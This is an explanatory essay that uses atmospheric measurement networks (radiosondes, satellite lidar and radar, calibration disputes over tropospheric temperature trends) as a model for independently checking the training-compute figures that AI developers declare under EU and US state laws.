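# Atmospheric measurement networks as a model for independent checks on AI training compute

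## What is measured and what is declared

Atmospheric measurement networks are the balloons, satellites and ground stations that weather services and climate scientists use to observe the air. Scientists use the readings to make forecasts, and also to check forecasts, climate records and satellite data against measurements from another source. The instruments work on different physical principles and tend to fail in different conditions, so an error in one often shows up as a disagreement with another.

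Governments now face a similar checking problem. Several laws impose duties based on how much computation was used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and the company that trained the model supplies the figure. Could independent observers verify that figure, much as balloon and satellite measurements are used to verify a forecast? The *operator* is the company or state that runs the AI chips and declares the amount of computation. An *observer* is a third party that measures or estimates the operator's computation independently of that declaration.

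### Forecasts, records and official figures

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and computes, in short time steps, how temperature, pressure, humidity and wind will change in each cell. It produces many specific predictions, such as that the air 5 km above Lisbon will be at −18 °C at noon tomorrow, which can be checked with a thermometer at that place and time. The model also needs a starting state, which forecasters produce by data assimilation, correcting the model's previous forecast with new observations, each weighted by its expected error. Forecasters can therefore use the same balloon reading to make a forecast and to test one, but the reading is not an independent test of the starting state it helped to produce.

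An official climate record is a claim about the past, for example that the air at a given height over a given station has cooled by a few tenths of a degree per decade. Supporting such a claim requires better measurements than weather forecasting does. Fujiwara, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Justification for high-ascent attainment for balloon radiosonde soundings* that weather services set up their balloon soundings for short-term forecasting and aviation, while long-term monitoring has to detect much smaller changes.

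For an emissions inventory, a government adds up how much of a gas its economy released, largely from its own statistics on fuel, industry and farming, and reports the total. Of the atmospheric figures, this one most resembles a company's statement about its computation because, unlike with temperature, whoever reports the number is also answerable for it.

### The instruments

A radiosonde is a balloon-borne instrument that measures temperature, humidity, pressure and wind as it rises and radios the readings down. This is called in-situ measurement because the sensor touches the air it measures. The balloon is thin rubber filled with hydrogen or helium. It climbs at about 5 metres per second, swells to roughly five times its launch diameter and bursts, rarely above 37 km. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, requires its members to maintain a basic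 land network with stations at most 500 km apart and soundings at least twice a day. The soundings must reach the height where pressure falls to 30 hectopascals, about 24.5 km.

A radiosonde's typical error comes from sunlight, which heats the temperature sensor above the temperature of the surrounding air and makes the humidity reading too dry. This is a systematic error, meaning that every daytime launch has it and averaging more launches does not remove it. *Radiosondes*, by Moore and Trent, describes how GRUAN, a small reference network, corrects for it. Technicians expose sondes to light in the laboratory at various pressures and airflows, measure the heating, and subtract it from the raw data. A station's long-term record can also jump when the station switches to a new model of sonde. The humidity series for 8 km above Lindenberg, Germany, has several such jumps between 1960 and 2012.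 According to Fujiwara and colleagues, virtually every sounding site in the world has undocumented instrument changes.

Lidar senses the atmosphere remotely by firing laser pulses and recording the light scattered back by air, clouds and particles. The delay of each echo gives the height it came from. A lidar on a satellite produces a vertical profile of thin cloud, dust and smoke along the orbit. Converting the signal into the desired quantity requires a calculation called a retrieval, which for lidar is based on the lidar equation and relies on assumptions that cannot be derived from the signal. Thick cloud extinguishes the beam, so the absence of an echo from below that point does not mean the air there is clear.

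Cloud radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through most of the cloud that stops a laser and reflect off droplets and ice crystals. Heavy rain absorbs and scatters so much of the pulse that the signal fades or disappears before it crosses the storm. The radar also misses much of the thinnest cloud, which lidar detects well. EarthCARE, a satellite that the European and Japanese space agencies launched in 2024, carries both instruments because each detects cloud that the other misses.

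Ground stations hold thermometers, barometers, rain gauges and sometimes equipment for sampling trace gases. Their records are long, and technicians can inspect the stations in person, which they cannot do with a satellite. But each station measures its own surroundings, so a new car park beside the thermometer raises the reading even though the region's climate has not changed.

### Training compute

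To train an AI model, a developer runs a program that makes predictions about the training data, measures how wrong they are, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The program repeats these steps many times, and each repetition consists of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic operations, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP).

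An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. Real workloads achieve only a share of that peak, called the utilisation. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Developers normally calculate total training compute rather than measure it directly. They use either the number of chips and the hours the chips ran, or the sizes of the model and its training data. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that the two calculations can differ by up to a factor of two even when the developer is honest.

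Erben and colleagues give several reasons for regulating by training compute. More compute has generally meant a more capable model. A developer can estimate the figure before training and knows it before release. Compute also rises with spending, so the rules fall on the companies best able to bear them; they cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to a training cost of very roughly $7 million. Finally, outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, can potentially verify the figure without access to trade secrets. A comparison with weather instruments can test only this last reason, and "potentially" is an important qualification. Erben and colleagues also concede that the link between compute and capability has weakened, as developers put more computation into generating synthetic training data and into the model's reasoning when it is used.

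### The thresholds in late 2026

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gives the original figure, although the Commission can change it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. CADE's *European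 Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

The provider sends the declaration to the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider knows that it will. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines extend this to the planning phase because developers allocate compute well in advance. Erben and colleagues tried to determine when a provider can be said to know. Infrastructure planning begins 3 to 12 months before training, when estimates are very uncertain. Small-scale experiments 2 to 6 weeks before training narrow them. They recommend that the provider notify the Commission once it has committed its resources, between a few days and two weeks before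 training starts. By then it can supply the cluster's specifications, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest planned duration.

A notification at that point is a forecast and the final count is a record, so an observer might find only one of them accurate. Providers also have to keep technical documentation, whether or not their models reach 10^25, and hand it to the authorities on request. It covers the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, so a regulator can compare the operation count with the time and energy figures. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million only since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

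California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the count includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, and the law also applies to developers who have only begun such a training run. Some duties are limited to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

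California also differs from Europe in what developers must file, and this matters more than its tenfold higher threshold. None of the main duties that the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists for SB 53 is to file the compute figure itself. A Californian developer applies the threshold to its own model and acts accordingly. In effect, it declares only whether it is above or below the threshold, so an outside observer has no published number to test.

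New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers must register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier AI law that starts in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework by September 2026. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also used a 10^26 threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

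### Understated and undeclared runs

An operator can mislead a regulator about training compute by declaring a run but giving too low a figure (an *understated* run) or by not declaring the run at all (an *undeclared* run). Erben and colleagues make the same distinction, between "under-reporting" and "non-declaring", and use it to sort the possible checks.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP but declares 9 × 10^24, less than a third of the true figure, which puts the model below the European threshold instead of above it. The simplest check is to require both calculations, from hardware and from model size, and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. If the company had falsified only one calculation, the gap would be about threefold, which is more than honest disagreement usually produces but far less than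 tenfold. If it had falsified both consistently, there would be no gap. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures cannot expose fraud, and that direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

An undeclared run has no reported figure to check, so the observer first has to find the chips. Erben and colleagues discuss two ways to do this: requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, and mapping large computing clusters from public reports, disclosure rules, satellite images and energy data. Executive Order 14110 had included a rule of the second kind, which required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, whatever they used it for. Europe would struggle to do either alone,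 since about 75% of data centres are outside it.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for verifying rules on AI training, shows why undeclared training runs are much harder to check. The inspector wants proof that a forbidden run did not happen. One way to get it is to establish which runs did happen on every chip and show that they left no capacity for another. This works only if the list of chips is complete, and an owner who has secretly acquired more chips can understate the total. Shavit therefore proposes monitoring the chip supply chain as well as inspecting the chips.

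A model that never leaves the company is even harder to discover. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators spot-check public models by testing their performance and estimating their training compute from the results, but regulators can't do this with an internal model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may nevertheless cover models that a company uses only in-house. He points to the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which an internal OpenAI research model had the broadest confirmed role.

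Some cases involve both an understated declaration and unreported computation. For example, a developer might split one run among several cloud companies and declare only the part that one of them hosted. To correct the declaration, an observer has to find the computation that nobody reported.

### The argument from analogy

The case for applying the atmospheric model to AI compute can be stated as six premises, each describing how atmospheric measurement works when it works well.

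1. Each instrument yields the quantity in question, directly or through a calculation from its signal.
2. Each instrument has a calibration: someone has compared it with a more trusted standard and has corrected or stated the difference.
3. The errors of the instruments are independent, so that agreement among them is evidence that they are right.
4. Together the instruments cover enough to notice what nobody has declared.
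5. The observed party does not shape the signal.
6. Observers may measure and publish freely.

If all six also hold for AI chips and the traces they leave, a comparable set of observers could verify declared training compute and detect undeclared runs.

Meteorology itself only partly satisfies the list. Calibration to the highest standard is rare: GRUAN had 14 certified stations in November 2024, whereas the wider climate network of radiosonde stations had 170 a decade earlier. The order of comparisons can weaken independence. Fujiwara and colleagues mention that scientists sometimes validate a weather model against radiosondes and then use the model to check a satellite, in which case a fault common to the radiosondes could affect the satellite check. Gaps in coverage are not random. Extreme cold makes the rubber brittle, so balloons burst early over the tropics at night and in the polar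 winter, and readings from the greatest heights come disproportionately from flights in less severe conditions. The network is still useful, so a shortfall on one premise need not invalidate the analogy. Whether it does depends on the size of the shortfall and on what the observers are looking for.

When a developer declares a run but understates its compute, observers already know which run to examine, so they need accuracy much more than coverage. Their estimates must be good enough to distinguish 9 × 10^24 FLOP from 3 × 10^25 FLOP. When a run is undeclared, observers have to look everywhere for it, but a crude estimate may be enough, since an unlisted cluster of 100,000 chips would need explaining at any plausible utilisation.

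Meteorologists seldom need to state the premises about the observed party and about freedom to publish, because the atmosphere has no motive to evade measurement, whereas an AI developer might. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that may profit from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Shavit's template is the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, rather than a weather network.

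## Reading a quantity from a signal: lidar profiles and satellite images of data centres

A balloon's thermometer touches the air it measures, so its reading needs only a modest correction. A lidar records how much light comes back and when, and a satellite camera above a data centre records roofs, pipes and fans. In both cases, the quantity users want has to be calculated from what the instrument records.

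A *forward model* starts from a known state of the world and predicts the signal that an instrument would record. For a lidar, it predicts how much light would return from a given amount of dust at a given height. A retrieval works backwards from the recorded signal to the state that produced it. This is usually harder because several different states can produce the same signal. To choose among them, the analyst needs an assumption or a second measurement. If the assumption is wrong, the result will be wrong too, and the analyst may not be able to detect the error from the signal.

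### The lidar equation

The forward model for a lidar is the lidar equation. In a simplified form, the power P that the instrument receives from distance r is

P(r) = C × β(r) × T(r) / r²

C is a constant for the instrument, which depends on the energy of the laser pulse, the size of the telescope and the efficiency of the detector. The division by r² accounts for the way scattered light spreads out as it returns. The backscatter coefficient, β, is the fraction of light that the air at that distance scatters back towards the instrument, per metre of path and per unit of solid angle. T is the share of light that survives the journey out and back:

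T(r) = exp(−2 ∫ α(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to r

The extinction coefficient, α, is the fraction of light that the air removes per metre, by absorbing it or scattering it in any direction. The factor of 2 is there because the light crosses the same air twice.

Air molecules contribute to both β and α, but their contribution can be calculated from temperature and pressure, which weather models supply. The particles' contributions are unknown, so after the analyst corrects for C and r², each height has one measurement and two unknowns, the particles' backscatter and extinction. For example, a satellite lidar might receive an echo from a faint layer 3 km above the ground, under clear air. It would receive the same echo if the layer scattered twice as much light back but haze above it let only half the light through on the round trip. Measuring at more heights does not help, because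 each new height adds one measurement and two unknowns.

With a simple lidar, the analyst solves this problem by assuming a value for the *lidar ratio*, the particles' extinction divided by their backscatter, in steradians (sr). That leaves one unknown at each height, and a standard procedure, the Klett-Fernald method, solves the profile step by step. But the ratio depends on the type of particle. At the ultraviolet wavelength that EarthCARE uses, it is about 20 sr for clean sea air, 40 to 60 sr for Saharan dust and often above 60 sr for smoke. An analyst who mistook sea salt for smoke would overestimate its extinction about threefold, and would then miscalculate how much light reached everything beyond it.

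### Separating molecules from particles

EarthCARE's lidar, ATLID, takes a second measurement instead. It uses a principle called high spectral resolution, which Krüger, Wirth and colleagues describe in *Validation of cloud macrophysical properties from the ATLID Level 2a products*. Air molecules move quickly in all directions, so the Doppler effect spreads the light they return over a slightly wider range of wavelengths. Dust, smoke and cloud particles are far heavier and move much more slowly, so the light they return stays close to the laser's original wavelength. ATLID has one channel that is sensitive mainly to the light from molecules and two that receive mainly the light from particles, one for each polarisation.

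The lidar equation then applies twice, once to each kind of light:

P_mol(r) = C_mol × β_mol(r) × T(r) / r²

P_par(r) = C_par × β_par(r) × T(r) / r²

In the molecular equation, β_mol is known from the density of the air, so T is the only unknown. The rate at which T falls with distance gives the total extinction, and subtracting the molecular extinction leaves the particle extinction. To find the particle backscatter, the analyst divides the particle signal by the molecular signal. Light in both signals has crossed the same air, so T and r² cancel, leaving the ratio of β_par to β_mol multiplied by a known constant. The two measurements are enough to solve for both unknowns, so the lidar ratio can be calculated instead of assumed.

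The method still depends on outside weather data for the air density. The processing also has to correct for a little of each kind of light leaking into the other's channel. The European Space Agency's software first calculates a lidar ratio from heavily averaged data, then uses it as the starting point for a statistical fit at finer resolution. A bad value from the first stage can carry over into the second.

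### Checking EarthCARE against other instruments

*Validation of EarthCARE/ATLID aerosol profiling products with ground-based PollyNET lidars* (Baars, Haarig and colleagues, 2026) compared ATLID's profiles with those of PollyNET, a network of ground lidars run from Leipzig. The PollyNET instruments measure at ATLID's wavelength, among others. At night they too can do without an assumed lidar ratio, but by a different method from ATLID's. They detect Raman scattering, the small amount of light that molecules send back at a shifted wavelength. The team chose seven overpasses, and for most of them the air over the station was similar to the air along the satellite's track. One ground lidar was aboard the research vessel Meteor, which sailed along the satellite's track in the Atlantic.

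| Place and date | Closest distance | Main target | Lidar ratio, satellite against ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dushanbe, Tajikistan, 2 September 2024 | 17 km | Dust | 45–50 sr in both |
| RV Meteor, 26 January 2025 | under 400 m | Ice cloud | No ground value |
| RV Meteor, 6 February 2025 | under 400 m | Smoke and dust | Ground lidar used the satellite's value |
| Mindelo, Cabo Verde, 1 June 2025 | 20 km | Dust above sea air | Agreed in the dust; 38 against about 20 sr in the sea air |
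| Leipzig, Germany, 26 June 2025 | 7.5 km | Dust mixed with other particles | 50–75 against 30–50 sr |
| Leipzig, Germany, 5 July 2025 | about 75 km | Smoke and pollution | Agreed from 1.8 to 2.8 km; too high just below |
| Invercargill, New Zealand, 24 October 2025 | 2.5 km | Very clean air | Good agreement, but only 10–13 sr near the ground |

ATLID's backscatter and extinction mostly agreed with the ground lidar within the stated uncertainties, and it placed the layers at the right heights. Its lidar ratio was less dependable. In the June case at Leipzig, Baars and colleagues traced the fault to a single bad profile in the first processing stage, which averages over as much as 100 km. That profile produced unrealistic error estimates, which let the calculation settle on lidar ratios that were too high. The second stage then used those ratios as its starting values. Backscatter still matched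 the ground lidar almost perfectly, so extinction was too high as well. In New Zealand, the lidar ratios near the ground were lower than any previously observed.

Sharp boundaries also caused errors in ATLID's data. Over the Atlantic, the lidar's depolarisation ratio, which indicates whether particles are round or irregular, jumped to unrealistic values at the bottom and top of an ice cloud. The software attached a large uncertainty to the value at the bottom, so a user could discard it, but a very small uncertainty to the value at the top. Baars and colleagues consider this ratio quantitatively unreliable for most dust and smoke in the current data, and they advise users to check all the lidar's data thoroughly before using them in research.

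The ship's daytime comparison on 6 February was less independent than the others. With the Sun almost overhead, the ship's lidar could not detect the faint Raman light, so the team had to assume a lidar ratio. They used the satellite's values, 65 sr for the smoke and dust and 20 sr for the sea air, so the close agreement in extinction came partly from using the same ratios. A sun photometer on board also measured how much the whole column of air dimmed direct sunlight. It gave an optical depth of 0.29, and the ship's lidar gave 0.30 ± 0.03. This is better evidence than the agreement in extinction, because the photometer's reading did not depend on a lidar ratio.

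Seven well-chosen cases can show how the instrument performs in suitable conditions, but not how often it goes wrong. Krüger and colleagues collected many more comparisons from 40 underflights, in which an aircraft flew directly beneath the satellite, covering more than 33,000 km between the tropics and the Arctic. ATLID captured the vertical distribution of cloud well, but the software overestimated the amount of ice cloud and placed cloud tops almost 300 m too high in different types of cloud. This systematic error alone is nearly as large as the 300 m accuracy requirement for cloud tops.

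EarthCARE's radar and ground radars in Europe rarely see the same cloud, because most of the ground radars look only straight up and the satellite seldom passes exactly overhead. Feuillard, Toledo Bittner and colleagues (2026) therefore compared statistics instead of individual clouds in *Validation of EarthCARE CPR reflectivity using the ACTRIS cloud radar network*. They used the satellite's observations of ice clouds within 200 km of four sites in France and Germany, over periods of roughly six to sixteen months. At each height, they compared the spread of echo strengths with measurements from seven ground radars at those sites. They left out profiles containing liquid water, because water weakens the signal differently depending on whether the radar looks from above or below.

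EarthCARE's echoes were on average 0.2 ± 0.4 decibels weaker than those of the ground radars, a difference of about 5%. The largest single difference was 1.5 ± 1.7 decibels, at Lindenberg. All seven ground radars trace their calibration to one portable radar, which technicians calibrated against a reflector, so the check is independent of the satellite. But the portable radar's own uncertainty is 0.8 decibels, and comparing more radars calibrated from it does not reduce that uncertainty. The ±0.4 is therefore too narrow a range for the satellite's absolute accuracy, though the result still rules out a large calibration error.

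### From cooling fans to operations per second

For a data centre, the forward model uses the number of chips to predict how much cooling equipment, such as fans, the building needs. The chips draw electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the equipment must remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group runs this calculation backwards for its public database, which covers somewhat under half of the world's AI computing capacity.

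The analyst must first confirm that a building is a data centre. Epoch AI looks for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories seldom have all three. The analyst then identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans, which requires images with each pixel covering 30 cm or less. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans on top, while a cooling tower, which removes heat by evaporating water, has a few much larger ones.

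Epoch AI converts the count into cooling capacity using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. The inputs are the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor area of each unit. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document lists the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

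The next quantity is IT power, the electrical power that the computing equipment draws, without cooling and other overheads:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly above 1, because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by another factor, normally 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

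The number of chips then follows from

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same machines, and the IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. Where it lacks separate figures, it uses 1.74 for the two together. Finally,

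peak performance = chip quantity × peak operations per second per chip

Epoch AI counts operations on 8-bit numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs up to 1.979 × 10^15 of these per second, about twice its rate for 16-bit numbers. Dividing a site's peak performance by the H100's peak 8-bit rate gives the site's capacity in "H100-equivalents".

A hypothetical site with 100 MW of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts would hold about 57,000 chips, given the combined overhead of 1.74. If each can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second, the site's peak is about 1.15 × 10^20 operations per second, or 58,000 H100-equivalents.

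### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors. In two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

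The range of 77% to 118% may make the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference values. A test on sites not used in the tuning would be stronger evidence.

The factor of 1.4 also applies only to power, and the step from power to operations depends heavily on the type of chip, which an image does not show. Unless the company has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers them from estimates of which chips the owner had bought by that date, allowing three months for installation. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the site contains four types of Google chip. It puts the site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or about 2,290 per megawatt. An analyst who had the power right but assumed the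 wrong mix of chips could therefore be off by more than a factor of two.

The estimate also depends on an assumption about the type of cooling. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts. The same fans imply a much lower capacity when they belong to air-cooled condensers. As with a wrong lidar ratio, a wrong assumption produced a wrong estimate from a sound observation. Epoch AI noticed the error because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. If the mistake had inflated a plausible figure by half, the building's size might not have revealed it.

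Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside for an analyst to count, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. The analyst cannot conclude that such a building is empty, just as a lidar user cannot conclude that the air under a thick cloud is clear. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it can also run the forward model, multiplying the chip count by server power per chip and by 1.14 to predict IT power. It trusts this estimate more than the one from cooling equipment, but chip information is harder to get. Permits and company statements provide further checks. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of power to compare.

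### Ajman and Colossus

Checking what a company says about its buildings requires fewer assumptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses ordinary satellite photographs to examine two sites, including a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion around August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

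Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for an initial phase. The satellite images supported the later date. Checking the schedule required no model of cooling or chips, because construction is visible from above.

The other site was Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trains its models. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one planned substation. The images showed another substation of about the same size, so the analyst inferred a further 150 MW, which matched the additional supply the utility had announced. Aerial photographs from March 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, but xAI had been offered permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

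The images gave a less precise estimate of the site's total power. Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 200 and 500 MW for Colossus. The published figure of 300 MW falls within that range, but so would many others. Someone who had worked on Epoch AI's image analysis also wrote the Federation of American Scientists report, so this case illustrates the method but does not test it independently.

### Capacity and use

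In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or how much power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists summarises their argument and accepts much of it. An ordinary satellite photograph cannot show the chips or what they are doing. The federation recommends such images for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity, but says they are poorly suited to finding data centres in unknown locations.

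Epoch AI's chain partly answers the objection about numbers. A range of 200 to 500 MW is wide, but it distinguishes Colossus from a 20 MW site. The objection about chip type is harder to answer, because Epoch AI gets the type from sales and ownership records, not the image. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the broader claim that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres at all. Heavy electricity use is not specific to AI either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw up to 500 MW.

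Satellite images can sometimes show that a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites cars at the entrances and coloured streaks on many of the cooling fans as evidence that two of Meta's buildings are operating. The streaks appear because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and a turning blade moves in between. They show that the fans are turning but not how fast, so analysts cannot tell how much heat the fans are removing.

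Thermal cameras may also help identify working data centres, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests might stand out by keeping a nearly constant temperature all day. The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 that can resolve details 3.5 m across. A thermal image can show that machines are running, but not whether they are training AI. The satellite's predecessor recorded heat from a cryptocurrency mine, which does no AI training, in an image Space.com published in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Even in an AI data centre, the same heat could come from training a model or from answering users' questions.

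It could also come from someone else's work. AI companies rent chips from cloud companies under terms that are often secret, and Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative". An observer who knew the building's exact capacity might still not know which company's declaration to compare it with.

The computation in a training run is the product of four things:

training compute = peak performance of the site × share of its chips in the run × utilisation × running time

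An image helps to estimate peak performance but gives almost no information about the other three factors, so it provides an upper limit. An observer could use that limit to rule out a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents as the sole host of a month-long run above the European threshold, because even at its full peak rate the site could perform only about 5 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with proposed verification methods, describes a similarly limited role for satellites, which are expected to reveal major discrepancies between declared and actual infrastructure, but with less precision than an inspection on the ground.

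The limit for a large site is too high to expose an understated run. At 40% utilisation, the hypothetical 100 MW site would perform 9 × 10^24 operations in a little over two days and 3 × 10^25 in about seven and a half. The European threshold lies between these two totals, but the building, its fans and its substation would look the same after either run. An observer would need a measurement that covers the whole period, such as a record from the site's power meters, to tell the runs apart.

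## Calibration, and what counts as an operation

A power meter can record a data centre's consumption for months, but the record is useful only if the meter measures the same way on the last day as on the first. Climate scientists need this stability over decades but have not always had it. In the 1990s, satellites and balloons showed the lower atmosphere cooling slightly, while thermometers at the surface showed warming and models predicted warming at both levels. Scientists eventually traced much of the disagreement to satellite and balloon errors that had changed over time.

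### The dispute over tropospheric warming

Models and simpler physical arguments both suggest that the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere (up to about 10 to 15 km), should warm at least as much as the surface. Between 1979 and 1995, the surface warmed by about 0.13 °C per decade. But John Christy and Roy Spencer, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), had compiled a satellite record in which the lower troposphere cooled by 0.05 °C per decade over the same period. Balloon data seemed to confirm the cooling.

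The satellites measured temperature remotely. Since late 1978 a series of American weather satellites had carried Microwave Sounding Units, which record the microwaves that oxygen molecules give off. The strength of the microwaves depends on the temperature of the air. Looking almost straight down, the instrument receives a signal from a thick layer centred about 7 km up, which includes some of the stratosphere above. The stratosphere was cooling, so Christy and Spencer needed to remove its influence. They combined the near-vertical views, T_N, with slanted views, T_L, which pick up more of their signal from higher air:

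T_lower = 4 × T_N − 3 × T_L

The result represents air about 3.5 km up. But the formula also multiplies any small error in the two views by three or four.

In 1998 two scientists at Remote Sensing Systems, a research company in California, found an error of this kind. Drag from the thin upper air had lowered the satellites by about 20 km over 17 years, which changed the angle at which the slanted views met the Earth. This produced a false warming of 0.052 °C per decade in the slanted views and 0.008 °C in the near-vertical ones. The formula, 4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052, turned these into a false cooling of about 0.12 °C per decade. The timing was consistent with this explanation, because the satellites fell fastest when the Sun was most active, and in those same years the lower troposphere appeared to cool relative to the air above it.

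Christy and Spencer then argued that other corrections largely cancelled this one, including a correction for the time of day. Each satellite crosses the equator at roughly the same local time on every orbit, but that time drifts over the years. A satellite that at first measures in the early afternoon may later measure in the evening, when the ground is cooler, and the record will show a cooling that did not happen.

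To correct for the drift, the UAH team had to know how temperature changes over the day. They estimated this by comparing views to the left and right of the satellite's track, where the local time is slightly different. Mears and Wentz, in *A New Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset Using Microwave Sounding Unit Measurements*, showed why this went wrong, using the example of an atmosphere that warms by 1 °C every hour. On the half of the orbit when local time is about 20 minutes earlier in the left-hand views, those views should give a temperature about 0.33 °C lower than the view directly below the satellite. The UAH calculation made it 0.61 °C higher because its formula gives negative weight to the outermost views, where local time is earliest and the air is therefore coldest.

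Mears and Wentz took the daily cycle from a climate model instead. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, reported that the UAH team acknowledged the mistake and issued a corrected version, and that one satellite, NOAA-11, accounted for most of the effect. According to RealClimate's *More satellite stuff* (2005), Mears and Wentz dated the error to 1998, the year the orbital decay was discovered. The faulty correction had therefore helped to hide the effect of correcting for orbital decay for about seven years.

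The balloons had a different problem, which was that manufacturers' better designs and corrections gradually reduced the error from sunlight heating the radiosonde sensors. Older daytime readings were therefore too warm by a larger amount than newer ones, which looked like cooling. Sherwood (2005), in *Radiosonde Daytime Biases and Late-20th Century Warming*, detected this without knowing when any station changed its equipment, by comparing soundings made 12 hours apart at the same station. Well above the ground, the true difference between day and night is 1 °C or less, and it should not have changed by more than about 0.02 °C per decade. In the tropical upper troposphere, however, daytime readings were about 0.5 °C warmer than night-time ones around 1971, and most of that difference had disappeared by the late 1990s.

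Sherwood also used satellite data to check this explanation. If sunlight was responsible, tropical stations that launched balloons only by day should show more false cooling than those that launched by day and night. The difference was 0.13 °C per decade, and the predicted difference was 0.12. The comparison used only the differences between stations in the satellite record, so an error in the satellites' overall trend would not have affected it.

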